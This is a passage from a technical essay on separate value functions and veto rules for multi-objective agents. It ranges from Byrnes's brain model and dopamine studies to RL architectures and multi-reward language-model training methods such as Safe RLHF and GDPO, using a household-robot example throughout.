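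The same lag limits the effect of new weights. If the family doubles the robot's weight on privacy, the robot can turn down option D immediately, but it may not think of drawing the blinds until it has learned that such plans now score well.

In April 2021, Byrnes told the reader who had asked about factored value functions that this mechanism "does not exist in the human brain". In August he added a note to the essay saying that the brain does more or less exactly what the essay describes. He said he was more confident in the design because he had developed a new model of how the brain makes decisions and because readers had pointed out machine learning research. The model was a hypothesis, so his change of mind did not rest on a decisive experiment.

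### Thought Assessors

Byrnes developed the model in a series of essays on brain-like AGI that he first published in 2022. It has three main parts:

- The *Thought Generator*, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or a perception.
- The *Thought Assessors*, mostly in the striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia) and the amygdala, each predict one thing about that thought, such as whether it will lead to a salty taste, goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone.
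- The *Steering Subsystem*, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, combines this scorecard with information about the body, such as hunger or pain, and produces an overall verdict that Byrnes calls *valence*. If the valence is negative, the thought disappears and another takes its place.

One Thought Assessor predicts valence, and the Steering Subsystem can accept or override this prediction. In an experiment with rats, one lever delivered sweet juice and another delivered very unpleasant salt water. When researchers then put the rats into a state that mimicked severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats went straight to the salt water lever. On Byrnes's account, the valence assessor still predicts something bad, but another assessor predicts salt, and the Steering Subsystem has information that the body needs it.

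Predictions for separate parts of a plan still have a role. In the 2021 version of the model, the striatum makes quick guesses about the pieces of a thought as the thought forms, and suppresses the less promising pieces. The finished thought then receives its scorecard.

A scorecard is not quite a value vector, because many of its entries, such as the one for goosebumps, are not goals. Byrnes also believes that the assessors mostly predict the next relevant signal from the Steering Subsystem, whereas a standard value function predicts the sum of all future rewards. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. A robot whose privacy score worked like this might rate a camera left on for a minute about the same as one left on for a year. A veto would treat both as losses, but any rule that weighs the size of a loss would give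 badly wrong results.

In an AGI built on this model, programmers would write the formula that combines the scores. Byrnes suggests it could be as simple as a weighted average, with weights that the programmers can change at any time. They could also use the lowest score, or veto any plan with a negative score on anything in a chosen list. Caution would then apply to kinds of reward, as in Smith's agents, rather than to parts of a plan.

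The designer would still have to choose a zero point. In Byrnes's model, a new plan competes with the current one, and the current plan returns if the new one looks worse. A veto that copied this comparison would make the robot stick to its current plan, as the job-holder does under Masatlioglu and Ok's rule. Compared with mopping, waiting is worth (−10, 1, −2), so the veto would prevent a robot that had started to mop from stopping to wait.

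Byrnes calls the scorecard "ersatz interpretability", an inferior substitute for real interpretability. Like his reward components, it would show engineers what makes a plan attractive, even when the plan serves a drive only through a long chain of steps. But it covers only questions that someone chose in advance, and an assessor's output may be wrong. He also notes that the Thought Generator and the Thought Assessors learn from different signals and can work against each other. A generator that learns to produce high-valence thoughts might produce some that the assessors misjudge.

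He has revised the series several times without abandoning this structure. In July 2024 he corrected much of the brain anatomy after deciding that some of what he had written about the basal ganglia and dopamine was mostly wrong. In his overview of a later round of changes, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he warns against relying on interpretability alone. An AGI would keep learning, so its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to examine it, and a less careful competitor might overtake them. He made further changes in June 2026.

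Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof of the model. He holds that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives, and that the cortex learns from scratch. In his overview, he lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides among those who would probably reject the claim about the cortex.

### Reward bases

A more precise model comes from Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*. They assume that the brain splits reward into components such as food and water, and that the animal's current needs set the weight of each:

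r(x) = Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(x)

Here x is the situation, rᵢ is the reward of type i, and mᵢ is the strength of the need for it, such as hunger or thirst. The animal learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type by TD learning and combines them with its current needs as weights:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Suppose one path is worth 4 for food and 1 for water, and another is worth 1 for food and 3 for water. An animal that weights food at 1 and water at 0.2 values the paths at 4.2 and 1.6 and takes the first. If the weights are reversed, the values become 1.8 and 3.2, and it takes the second without any new experience. An animal that had learned only the totals while both weights were 1 would have stored 5 and 4, and would keep taking the first path however thirsty it was.

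Millidge and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulated grid of 36 squares with three rewarding objects. While the weights were equal, the separate values added up to those of an ordinary TD agent. When the researchers halved the weight of one object and set another's to zero, the agent could calculate the new values immediately.

Their model also reproduces the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats, which ordinary TD learning can't explain. The rats might instead plan with a model of which lever leads to what, or store how often each situation leads to each later one. Millidge and colleagues consider these methods complex and note that researchers usually locate them in the cortex, but fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs.

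The model supports separate values but not a veto. It combines the values in a weighted sum, so enough food can make up for any loss of water. A designer who wanted an agent to refuse such losses would have to change how it combines the values.

Millidge and colleagues used evidence about how animals learn to develop a version in which each prediction error is also multiplied by the current need. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered while full. In another experiment, animals that were full when trained on a cue for food later had dopamine responses to the food but not to the cue, as if they had never learned that the cue predicted food.

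This would be a bad feature to copy in a household robot. If the family set the privacy weight to zero while they were on holiday, the robot would learn nothing about privacy, and its forecasts would be out of date when they returned. A designer can avoid this by applying the weights only when the robot chooses an action.

### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

If the brain learns separate values, the activity of some dopamine neurons should depend on the type of reward as well as on how much the animal wants it. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published study, by Lak and colleagues, that could test this. A monkey first chose between pictures that stood for different amounts of juice or banana, which showed how much it valued each. It then saw one picture at a time and received the reward 1.5 seconds later, while the researchers recorded its dopamine neurons.

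Lak and colleagues had found that these neurons signal subjective value, a common currency in which the monkey can compare juice with banana. The new analysis covered 19 neurons and confirmed that all responded more strongly to more valuable rewards. But in seven, the effect of value also depended on the type of reward. Testing 19 neurons at the 5% level should produce about one such result by chance. When Millidge and colleagues shuffled the reward types 1,000 times, they never found as many as seven such neurons.

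The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest portion of juice and the largest portion of banana. If every neuron signalled one overall prediction error, a neuron that responded strongly to one of these should also have responded strongly to the other. But the correlation between the two responses was close to zero and slightly negative. One neuron became less active than usual when the picture indicated the large banana portion. This would make sense if the neuron signalled errors about liquid, because the monkey had expected some juice on average and was now going to get none.

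Few neurons signalled only the food error or only the drink error. Most appeared to signal both, in different mixtures. In a simulation, Millidge and colleagues found that a network with randomly mixed signals could still learn the correct separate values.

Mixing makes the common-currency result easier to reconcile with separate values, because a neuron that gives food and drink equal weight looks just like one that signals total value. Mixing also means that a single neuron may not reveal the separate food and drink errors. Suppose the food error is 1 and the drink error is −1. A neuron that mixes them in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2 signals 0.6, and one that mixes them in proportions of 0.3 and 0.7 signals −0.4. Anyone who knows the proportions can recover both errors from the two signals together, but not from either one alone.

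Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary. It used a small sample from one animal and compared two basic needs, so it provides no evidence that a brain keeps separate values for honesty and kindness.

Studies of other animals strengthen the case for separate values for basic needs. In insects, different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. Millidge and colleagues cite a recent finding that some dopamine neurons in mammals respond more strongly to food and others to water.

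### Variation without separate goals

Dopamine neurons can also differ for reasons unrelated to separate goals. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that researchers have found dopamine responses to novelty, threat and movement in mammals, often in groups of neurons defined by the part of the striatum they connect to.

Some neurons may respond to what a reward is, independently of its value. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* describes earlier experiments in which dopamine neurons in rats and humans responded when an expected reward was replaced by a different but equally valuable one. Such signals might teach the animal which reward to expect, so that it can decide later how much it wants that reward. This offers another explanation for the monkey's neurons and the salt-deprived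 rats, because the brain may learn that a lever gives salt but assign the salt a value only when the animal makes a choice.

Lee and colleagues proposed a model in which each dopamine neuron calculates its prediction error from only some features of the situation, depending on its inputs. One neuron might rely on what the animal sees and another on its position, while both predict the same reward. The model is closer to Byrnes's 2020 account, which has separate predictions for the parts of a thought, than to his proposal to divide reward by kind. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a visual dopamine signal in one part of the striatum that fits the model, but adds that the signal might instead come from a different visual area of the brain.

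A similar division appears outside the dopamine system. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* found neurons in four macaque brain areas that signalled prediction errors about particular features of a stimulus. These errors were most common for the feature that determined the reward. The signals could help an animal learn that a picture's colour mattered and its shape didn't, but the animal was still working for one reward.

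Two papers published in *Nature* in 2025 concern dopamine neurons that are tuned to different time scales and reward sizes. Neurons with different time scales can make different predictions about the same reward, so the difference doesn't imply different goals. For example, if a reward of 10 is due in three steps, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 predicts 7.29, and one with a factor of 0.5 predicts 1.25. An agent could use a set of such predictions to estimate when a reward will come, and predictions tuned to different sizes to estimate how large it might be. Both would help an agent that is cautious because it is uncertain, but a household robot couldn't use either to recognize that a plan makes the home safer and less private.

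The brain may also divide value into gains and losses. Pumphrey, in a summary for the University of Oxford, describes a theory in which the basal ganglia learn an action's payoffs and costs separately and weigh them according to the animal's motivational state. A designer could make an agent of this kind cautious by changing one setting, the weight of costs relative to payoffs. Mopping has payoffs of 12 and a cost of 1, so the robot would refuse to mop if it weighted costs more than 12 times as heavily as payoffs. But it would no longer record which goal the cost affected, so it couldn't be strict about safety and relaxed about housework.

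## Separate value functions in reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents that don't imitate the brain have used separate value functions since at least 2003, and one of them outscored human players at an Atari game. An ordinary agent can therefore have the value vector that a veto acts on. Training the value functions to forecast what the agent will actually do is harder, because the most common method makes them too optimistic.

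### Many forecasts from one stream of experience

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that learns many value functions at once. Each belongs to a *demon*, a small learner that answers one question about the future. Four choices define the question: which policy to follow, which reward to count, when to stop counting, and what final reward to add at that point. The reward need not be anything the designer wants. For example, in a game, a demon whose reward is 1 for every move until the end predicts how many moves are left.

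The robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its demons learn about many. Each demon therefore learns from the short stretches in which the robot happens to act as that demon's policy would, which is called *off-policy* learning. Some demons forecast the results of a given policy, and others learn the best policy for their own reward. Computation per time step stays constant, so the robot can learn while it drives around. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) cites earlier work in which a mobile robot accurately learned thousands of value functions in real time, all for a single policy.

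The household robot could have three demons, one each for the task, safety and privacy. If all three estimated the value of the policy the robot follows, their estimates would make up that policy's value vector.

### Specialists and an arbitrator

Horde is mainly a way to build up knowledge. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use separate value functions to choose actions. They build an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. Every subagent sends its Q-values for all available actions to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest total Q-value.

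Russell and Zimdars say this has advantages over designs in which subagents only recommend actions. In the six-option example, for instance, the task and privacy subagents would both recommend mopping (A), and the safety subagent would recommend going through every room with the video on (D). Both options break the non-negativity rule, so a cautious arbitrator that received only these recommendations would have to wait. If it received all the Q-values, it could also consider B, C and E. A designer who wants a veto can put it in the arbitrator, although the subagents' forecasts may then need retraining.

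van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same division to make a single goal easier to learn. Their method, HRA, splits one reward into parts that add up to the original, learns a value function for each part and chooses by the sum:

Q_HRA(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_n(s, a)

Each part of the reward should depend on only a few features of the situation. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats pellets and fruit, and loses a life if a ghost touches her. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) has a separate reward for each object. The value of a pellet depends only on where the pellet and the player are, so each value function has to cover about a thousand states, whereas the whole game has around 10⁷⁷.

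With close to 1,800 value functions, HRA scored 25,304 points from the normal start and 23,770 from random points in human games. The human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning agents had reached 6,673 and 2,251. The researchers gave HRA the position of every object and specified how to divide the reward. But an ordinary agent that received the positions in the same form scored only 2,423 and 589, so that information doesn't explain HRA's higher scores by itself. HRA later reached the maximum of 999,990 by memorising and replaying sequences of moves that had completed a level. This worked because the game starts the same way each time, so the maximum score doesn't show that the agent could handle new situations.

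Designers also split rewards for numerical reasons. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a method that learns on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method keeps one value function for negative rewards and another for the rest.

### Successor features

When a family changes the weights on its goals, the robot's old forecasts may assume behaviour that is no longer the best. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by keeping forecasts for several policies. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features, φ · w. The *successor features* ψ of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of those features if the agent takes action a and then follows π:

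ψ^π(s, a) = φ + γ × (expected value of ψ^π(s′, π(s′)))

The value of the action under any weights is then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

If the features are the rewards for the separate objectives, ψ is exactly the value vector of the policy.

Suppose the household robot has time for one of two jobs in the study. Sorting papers with its camera on is worth 8 for the task and −4 for privacy, while drawing the blinds is worth 0 for the task and 3 for privacy. If both weights are 1, sorting totals 4 and drawing the blinds totals 3, so the robot sorts the papers. If the family triples the weight on privacy, the totals become −4 and 9, and the robot draws the blinds. It doesn't need to learn anything new because it already has a stored policy for each job.

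Barreto and colleagues let an agent combine its stored policies by taking, at every step, the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the combined policy is at least as good as each stored policy, apart from a loss due to errors in the value estimates. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of up to 0.1 could reduce the expected return by up to 2 points.

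The proof covers weighted sums but not vetoes. With a veto, switching policies brings back the problem of the open front door. The robot may open the door under a stored policy that would later close it, then switch to a policy that leaves it open.

### When every objective expects to be in charge

Successor features keep the two jobs in the study apart. Ordinary Q-learning, applied separately to each objective, mixes them. Its training target for objective j is

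r_j + γ × max over a′ of Q_j(s′, a′)

which assumes that objective j alone will choose every later action. The task function expects the robot to sort the papers, so it values going into the study at 8. The privacy function expects the robot to draw the blinds, so it values the same step at 3. Together they give (8, 3), which neither job can produce.

The robot could load the dishwasher, worth (5, 0), instead of going into the study. This is the best choice, since the two jobs in the study have true totals of 4 and 3. But a robot that adds up its values compares 11 for the study with 5 for the dishwasher and goes into the study. A robot that first applies the non-negativity rule also goes in, since (8, 3) contains no loss. Inside, the first robot sorts the papers and ends up with a privacy loss it didn't foresee. The second refuses to sort them, draws the blinds and gets no housework done.

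The error always goes in the same direction, because letting each function choose its own action can never give a lower total than making them share one:

Σⱼ max over a of Qⱼ(s, a) ≥ max over a of Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a)

Forecasts of this kind are useful in attainable utility preservation, but they are a serious fault when used to veto actions. A safety function trained this way rates opening the front door as harmless because its forecast has the robot closing the door immediately, even if the robot will actually go off to mop.

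Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of forecast *egocentric* and compare it with two others. An *agnostic* function assumes that the robot will act at random from the next step on. An *empathic* function assumes that the robot will act as its combined rule directs. Here are the forecasts for going into the study:

| What the forecast assumes about the next job | Task | Privacy | Total |
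|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each objective chooses for itself | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| The robot chooses at random | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| The robot takes the highest sum | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| The robot applies the veto, then the sum | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The robot loads the dishwasher with any of the last three forecasts. But the random forecast would make the veto reject the study even if the robot had nothing else to do, although drawing the blinds harms nothing. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent relying on this kind of forecast would avoid crossing a bridge, because someone moving at random would probably fall off.

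HRA used random forecasts in Ms. Pac-Man and had a related problem. Its score rose to about 10,000 and then started to fall. As it learned to predict the ghosts better, it avoided them more, and when only a few pellets remained, the pellets' small values couldn't outweigh the danger. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight on the ghosts to match.

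### Training on what the agent really does

The direct remedy is to change the training target to

r_j + γ × Q_j(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that the whole agent takes next. Russell and Zimdars do this with Sarsa, a method that learns from the next action actually taken, and report that it leads to the best overall policy for the sum, whereas separate Q-learning doesn't. Lin and colleagues' RD² agent is built much like HRA, but, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) explains, all its value functions use the next action that has the highest sum.

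Laroche and colleagues prove the same result for their empathic agents, provided that every value function receives a full description of the state. This requirement can cancel much of the benefit of dividing the problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet's value function is easy to learn because its input leaves out all the other pellets. But the player's next move depends on those pellets, so the function can't reliably predict that move without them. The proof doesn't cover functions with such partial information, although Laroche and colleagues never saw training fail to converge.

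Proofs for agents that add their value functions together also don't apply to agents that use a veto. When a small error reverses a veto, the agent acts differently on the next step, which changes the correct forecasts for all the objectives. If the family later relaxes the veto, every forecast based on it is out of date.

Inaccurate forecasts can be more practical when data are scarce, because they are easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a small grid with five pieces of fruit, some to learn the true values of the best policy and others to learn egocentric values. With perfect learning, the true values would have led to much better play, but the networks learned the egocentric values more easily from so few examples. They learned even faster when each piece of fruit had a separate value. The advantage tended to disappear when the discount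 factor was close to 1.

### Held in place by two good options

Egocentric forecasts can also stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose the robot has enough charge for one job before it must return to its dock. It can sweep the hall, worth (1, 0), or draw the blinds, worth (0, 1), and the discount factor is 0.9. The task value of waiting one step assumes the robot will sweep next, while the privacy value assumes it will draw the blinds next, so waiting is worth (0.9, 0.9). This totals 1.8, compared with 1 for either job, so the robot waits. The values are the same at the next step, so it waits again.

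Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an *attractor*. If the agent can reach only one of two goals, worth r₁ and r₂, it stays put whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. They compare it to Buridan's ass, a donkey in a philosophical puzzle that dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the robot can get stuck even when one goal is better. With goals worth 3 and 2, the forecast value of waiting is 4.5, so it still doesn't move. Occasional random choices don't remove the problem, because the false forecast remains.

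With a lower discount factor, an agent that adds up its values will act. At 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the robot does one of the jobs. An agent with a veto still rejects both jobs, because relative to waiting, sweeping is worth (0.6, −0.4) and drawing the blinds (−0.4, 0.6). It rejects them at any discount factor above zero, although neither job harms anything. The losses that block the robot come from an inflated forecast for waiting, though to the family this looks like ordinary decision paralysis. If the robot is going to sweep next, the correct forecast for waiting is (0.9, 0) at the original discount factor. Sweeping now is then worth (0.1, 0) relative to waiting, so the robot accepts it.

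Laroche and colleagues tested the three kinds of forecast in Pac-Boy, a simplified game with an 11 × 11 maze, about 10²⁸ possible states and two ghosts that move at random. The agent gains 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. Each possible fruit location had its own value function, which they call an adviser. With egocentric forecasts and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came too close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly and could pass near ghosts without being caught, because its assumption that it would avoid them on the next move was correct.

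The agent with empathic forecasts also did nearly as well as possible, with a discount factor of 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, it outperformed the egocentric agent, even when the noise in the empathic agent's rewards had 100 times the variance. A low discount factor makes distant fruit worth so little that the noise hides it. The agent with random forecasts rarely ate all the fruit.

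Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any adviser than losing one turn. Scheduling tasks can meet this condition, because work on one job only delays the others. Movement tasks usually don't, since a step towards one piece of fruit may lead away from another. A discount factor of at most 1/(number of actions − 1) also rules out attractors if the agent can undo every move and never receives a negative reward. For movement in four directions, the limit is one third, at which a reward five steps away counts for only 0.4% of its full value.

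### A forecast at the moment of choice

To apply a veto, an agent needs an estimate of how each action would affect each objective before it acts. A Q-learning agent already has these estimates. An agent that plans with a world model can calculate them. For each action, it predicts the immediate reward vector and the next state, then adds the discounted value vector of that state to the reward vector. It does the same for waiting and subtracts that result from the result for each action.

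A pure policy-gradient agent has no such value estimates. Training makes actions more probable if they led to high reward. The trained network outputs only probabilities, perhaps 0.7 for mopping and 0.2 for clearing the stairs, which don't estimate how either action would affect safety. Many policy-gradient agents also train a critic, but it is usually used to judge actions during training. A critic normally estimates the value of a state, not of each action, so separate critics for safety and privacy would not be enough to veto particular actions.

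OpenAI Five, the reinforcement-learning agent that defeated the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, also made separate forecasts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes small extra networks, or *heads*, that take the agent's internal state as input and predict the probability of winning, each hero's final wealth rank within the team, and which enemy buildings the team will soon destroy. OpenAI trained them on 30-second segments of play. When a segment didn't include the outcome, OpenAI used the head's own prediction at the end of the segment as the training label, much as in TD learning. Training most of the heads didn't alter the rest of the network.

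In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) used heads of this kind to interpret the agent. Separate predictions of kills and deaths helped them tell whether a hero was attacking or fleeing. They also found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. The agent therefore contained information about several kinds of outcome, although it had learned from one combined reward.

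The heads were not used to choose how the heroes moved and fought. They predicted outcomes under the current policy and did not compare the available actions. Before a game, however, a program used one head to choose heroes by calculating the probability of winning with each possible line-up. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 pairs of teams, few enough to calculate these probabilities in advance. The program picked the hero with the best result against the opponent's strongest reply. Another program used the predicted wealth ranks to decide which heroes should buy items for the team.

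A designer could add a veto to a policy-gradient agent by training a head for each objective that takes a proposed action as input. The policy would propose several actions, and the heads would screen them, with waiting always included as an option. But the heads would have been trained on experience from an agent without a veto, so their forecasts would describe that agent's behaviour. The designer would have to add the veto, collect new experience and retrain the heads.

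### Thresholds in deep networks

Some existing deep agents could come close to the non-negativity rule. Dornheim's *gTLO* (2022) combines thresholded lexicographic ordering with a deep Q-network, and learns policies for many different thresholds together instead of training a new agent for each. Dornheim tested it on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with image input and on a manufacturing process that presses sheet metal into shape, and reports promising results. Setting the thresholds to the forecasts for waiting would in effect give such an agent a veto.

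Dornheim notes that earlier threshold Q-learning works only for tasks that end, and only if the protected objectives receive their rewards at the end. It would therefore not suit a household robot that has to protect privacy, which it could violate at any moment. He also discusses a deep version of Pareto Q-learning, whose published results suggest that it can handle only simple descriptions of the state and gives very rough estimates of the Pareto front.

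In his February 2026 thesis, *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke wrote that most existing learning methods assume a single objective. For multi-objective learning, he breaks the search for the Pareto front into single-objective problems, which researchers can solve with well-established algorithms.

None of these agents tests a strict non-negativity rule. HRA and Q-decomposition sum their values, successor features use weighted sums, and OpenAI Five's heroes choose actions without using the heads' outputs. Smith and colleagues tested conservative rules, but only in small grid worlds with values stored in tables. Ms. Pac-Man would be a much harder test because, with a separate safety objective for each of the four ghosts, a step away from one ghost is often a step towards another. A strict veto could leave the player standing still while both ghosts closed in.

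## Separate value functions in language models

A language model may be trained with separate rewards for accuracy, brevity and safety and still not predict any of them when it answers. Like a pure policy-gradient agent, it outputs only probabilities for its possible actions. Each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward usually comes only when the response is complete.

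Developers often train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic to forecast the final reward from unfinished text. Training makes a response more probable if it does better than the critic expected, and the size of the difference is called the *advantage*. Developers normally discard the critic when training ends. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, has no critic at all. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response j is

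Aⱼ = (rⱼ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean does the critic's job, but it exists only after the model has finished every response.

A saved critic would be more useful in a language model than in most other agents. A critic that values only states usually can't compare actions, but a language model's action only adds text to the state. A developer can therefore value a possible sentence by adding it to the text and running the critic on the result. Running one critic for each objective would give a vector of values for the sentence.

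### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to keep two objectives apart during training. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Training maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined objective as the expected value of

r − λ(c − d)

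where r is the reward and c the cost of a response. The multiplier λ is an exchange rate between harm and helpfulness, and training adjusts it. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it. Dai and colleagues also estimate separate advantages for reward and cost with a method that relies on critics, so the training process does contain separate forecasts for the two objectives.

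The cost model has a meaningful zero. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the model learns both from comparisons of which of two responses is safer and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, as they do for ordinary reward models. The labels fix it, because training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below. Under the formula for the labels, a response with cost c has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−c)) of being unsafe. A cost of zero therefore means a 50% chance that the response is unsafe, which is a permissive limit for a veto. A limit of −3 would correspond to a probability of about 5%.

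But the limit applies to the average. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, and the model meets a limit of zero despite the harmful response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers relaxed the limit to an average because it is hard to train a neural network to keep the cost of every possible response below zero. A veto at the moment of choice is easier because it has to check only the responses the model is considering.

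*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten the limit on cost, including one designed to give a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while it generates text.

### Normalising each reward separately

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards up first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose a model writes two drafts, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the first draft earns nothing, GRPO gives the drafts advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one point or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

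Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ (rₖⱼ − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ)

The second draft's advantage is now 0.71 if it earns one point and 1.41 if it earns two. Normalising the advantages again across the whole training batch keeps them from growing as the designer adds rewards.

Separate normalisation also changes how much each reward counts. The table shows four drafts with equal weights, before the batch step.

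| Draft | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO scores the first three drafts equally. GDPO scores the first one higher because only one draft in the group was correct, whereas two were short. The weight of correctness relative to brevity therefore depends partly on the results of the other drafts in the group.

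GDPO can't distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give the example of three drafts that each have a total reward of 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward taken separately. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the other. But with equal weights these cancel when GDPO adds them, so the model still learns nothing about which draft is better.

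In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the original model was right 29.8% of the time, but 91.5% of its responses exceeded the limit. GRPO reduced the share of responses over the limit to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO reduced it to 6.5% with an accuracy of 29.4%. GDPO's advantage was smaller with larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the other tests.

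Changing the weights on the two goals gave little control over the balance between them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong AIME responses, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The model learned the easier goal first whatever its weight. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

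Such a condition resembles a threshold in thresholded lexicographic ordering, since brevity counts only once the answer is correct. But it applies to the reward during training and doesn't restrict what the model can do afterward. The model trained this way still got 42% of the AIME problems wrong.

When Liu and colleagues trained a coding model with rewards for passing tests and being brief, 13.2% of its programs on one set of problems were faulty. Adding a third reward, for programs that ran without errors, cut that share to 2.5%, and the model passed almost as many tests as before. Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) uses it for a system that improves prompts for image generators.

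GDPO's normalised rewards can't be used to veto a draft, because they only measure how it compares with the group average. Suppose four drafts have privacy scores of −5, −5, −5 and −1. The last draft gets a privacy advantage of 1.5, although it still discloses something private. A veto needs a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, which has to come from elsewhere, such as the cost model in Safe RLHF.

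### Merging models trained on different goals

A developer can also train one model for each objective and combine them afterwards. In *Rewarded Soups*, Ramé and colleagues average the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All the models start as copies of the same language model. The developer trains one copy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then computes each parameter of the merged model as

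θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

where the weights add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.6 in the helpful model and 0.1 in the harmless one, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.3. The developer can change the balance by repeating this calculation, without further training.

The merged model has no value functions. Its scores may differ from the average of the original models' scores, because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. If one model scores (10, 0) on two objectives and the other scores (0, 10), an equal mixture might score more or less in total than the average, (5, 5), so the developer has to test each mixture. The mixing weights are also the same for every prompt, so a family that wants more caution about medicines than about recipes can't get it from a single merged model.

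In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) compared merged models with methods that choose among candidate texts while writing. They tried six pairs of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The merged models had lower worst-case rewards than a method that gave both objectives equal weight at each choice. But this method could choose among 16 candidates each time, whereas a merged model writes only one response.

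Keeping the original models separate would not provide a veto either. The harmless model might assign a low probability to a dangerous sentence, but it can also assign a low probability to a sentence that is unusual or badly written, so a low probability is not necessarily a prediction of harm.

### Choosing text by its lowest value

Son and colleagues propose robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which keeps a separate value function for each objective while the model writes. The function V_g predicts the final reward on objective g if the original language model, called the reference model, completes the text. To train these functions, the reference model writes complete responses, and a reward model for each objective scores them. Each V_g is then trained to predict the final score on its objective from every unfinished version of the response.

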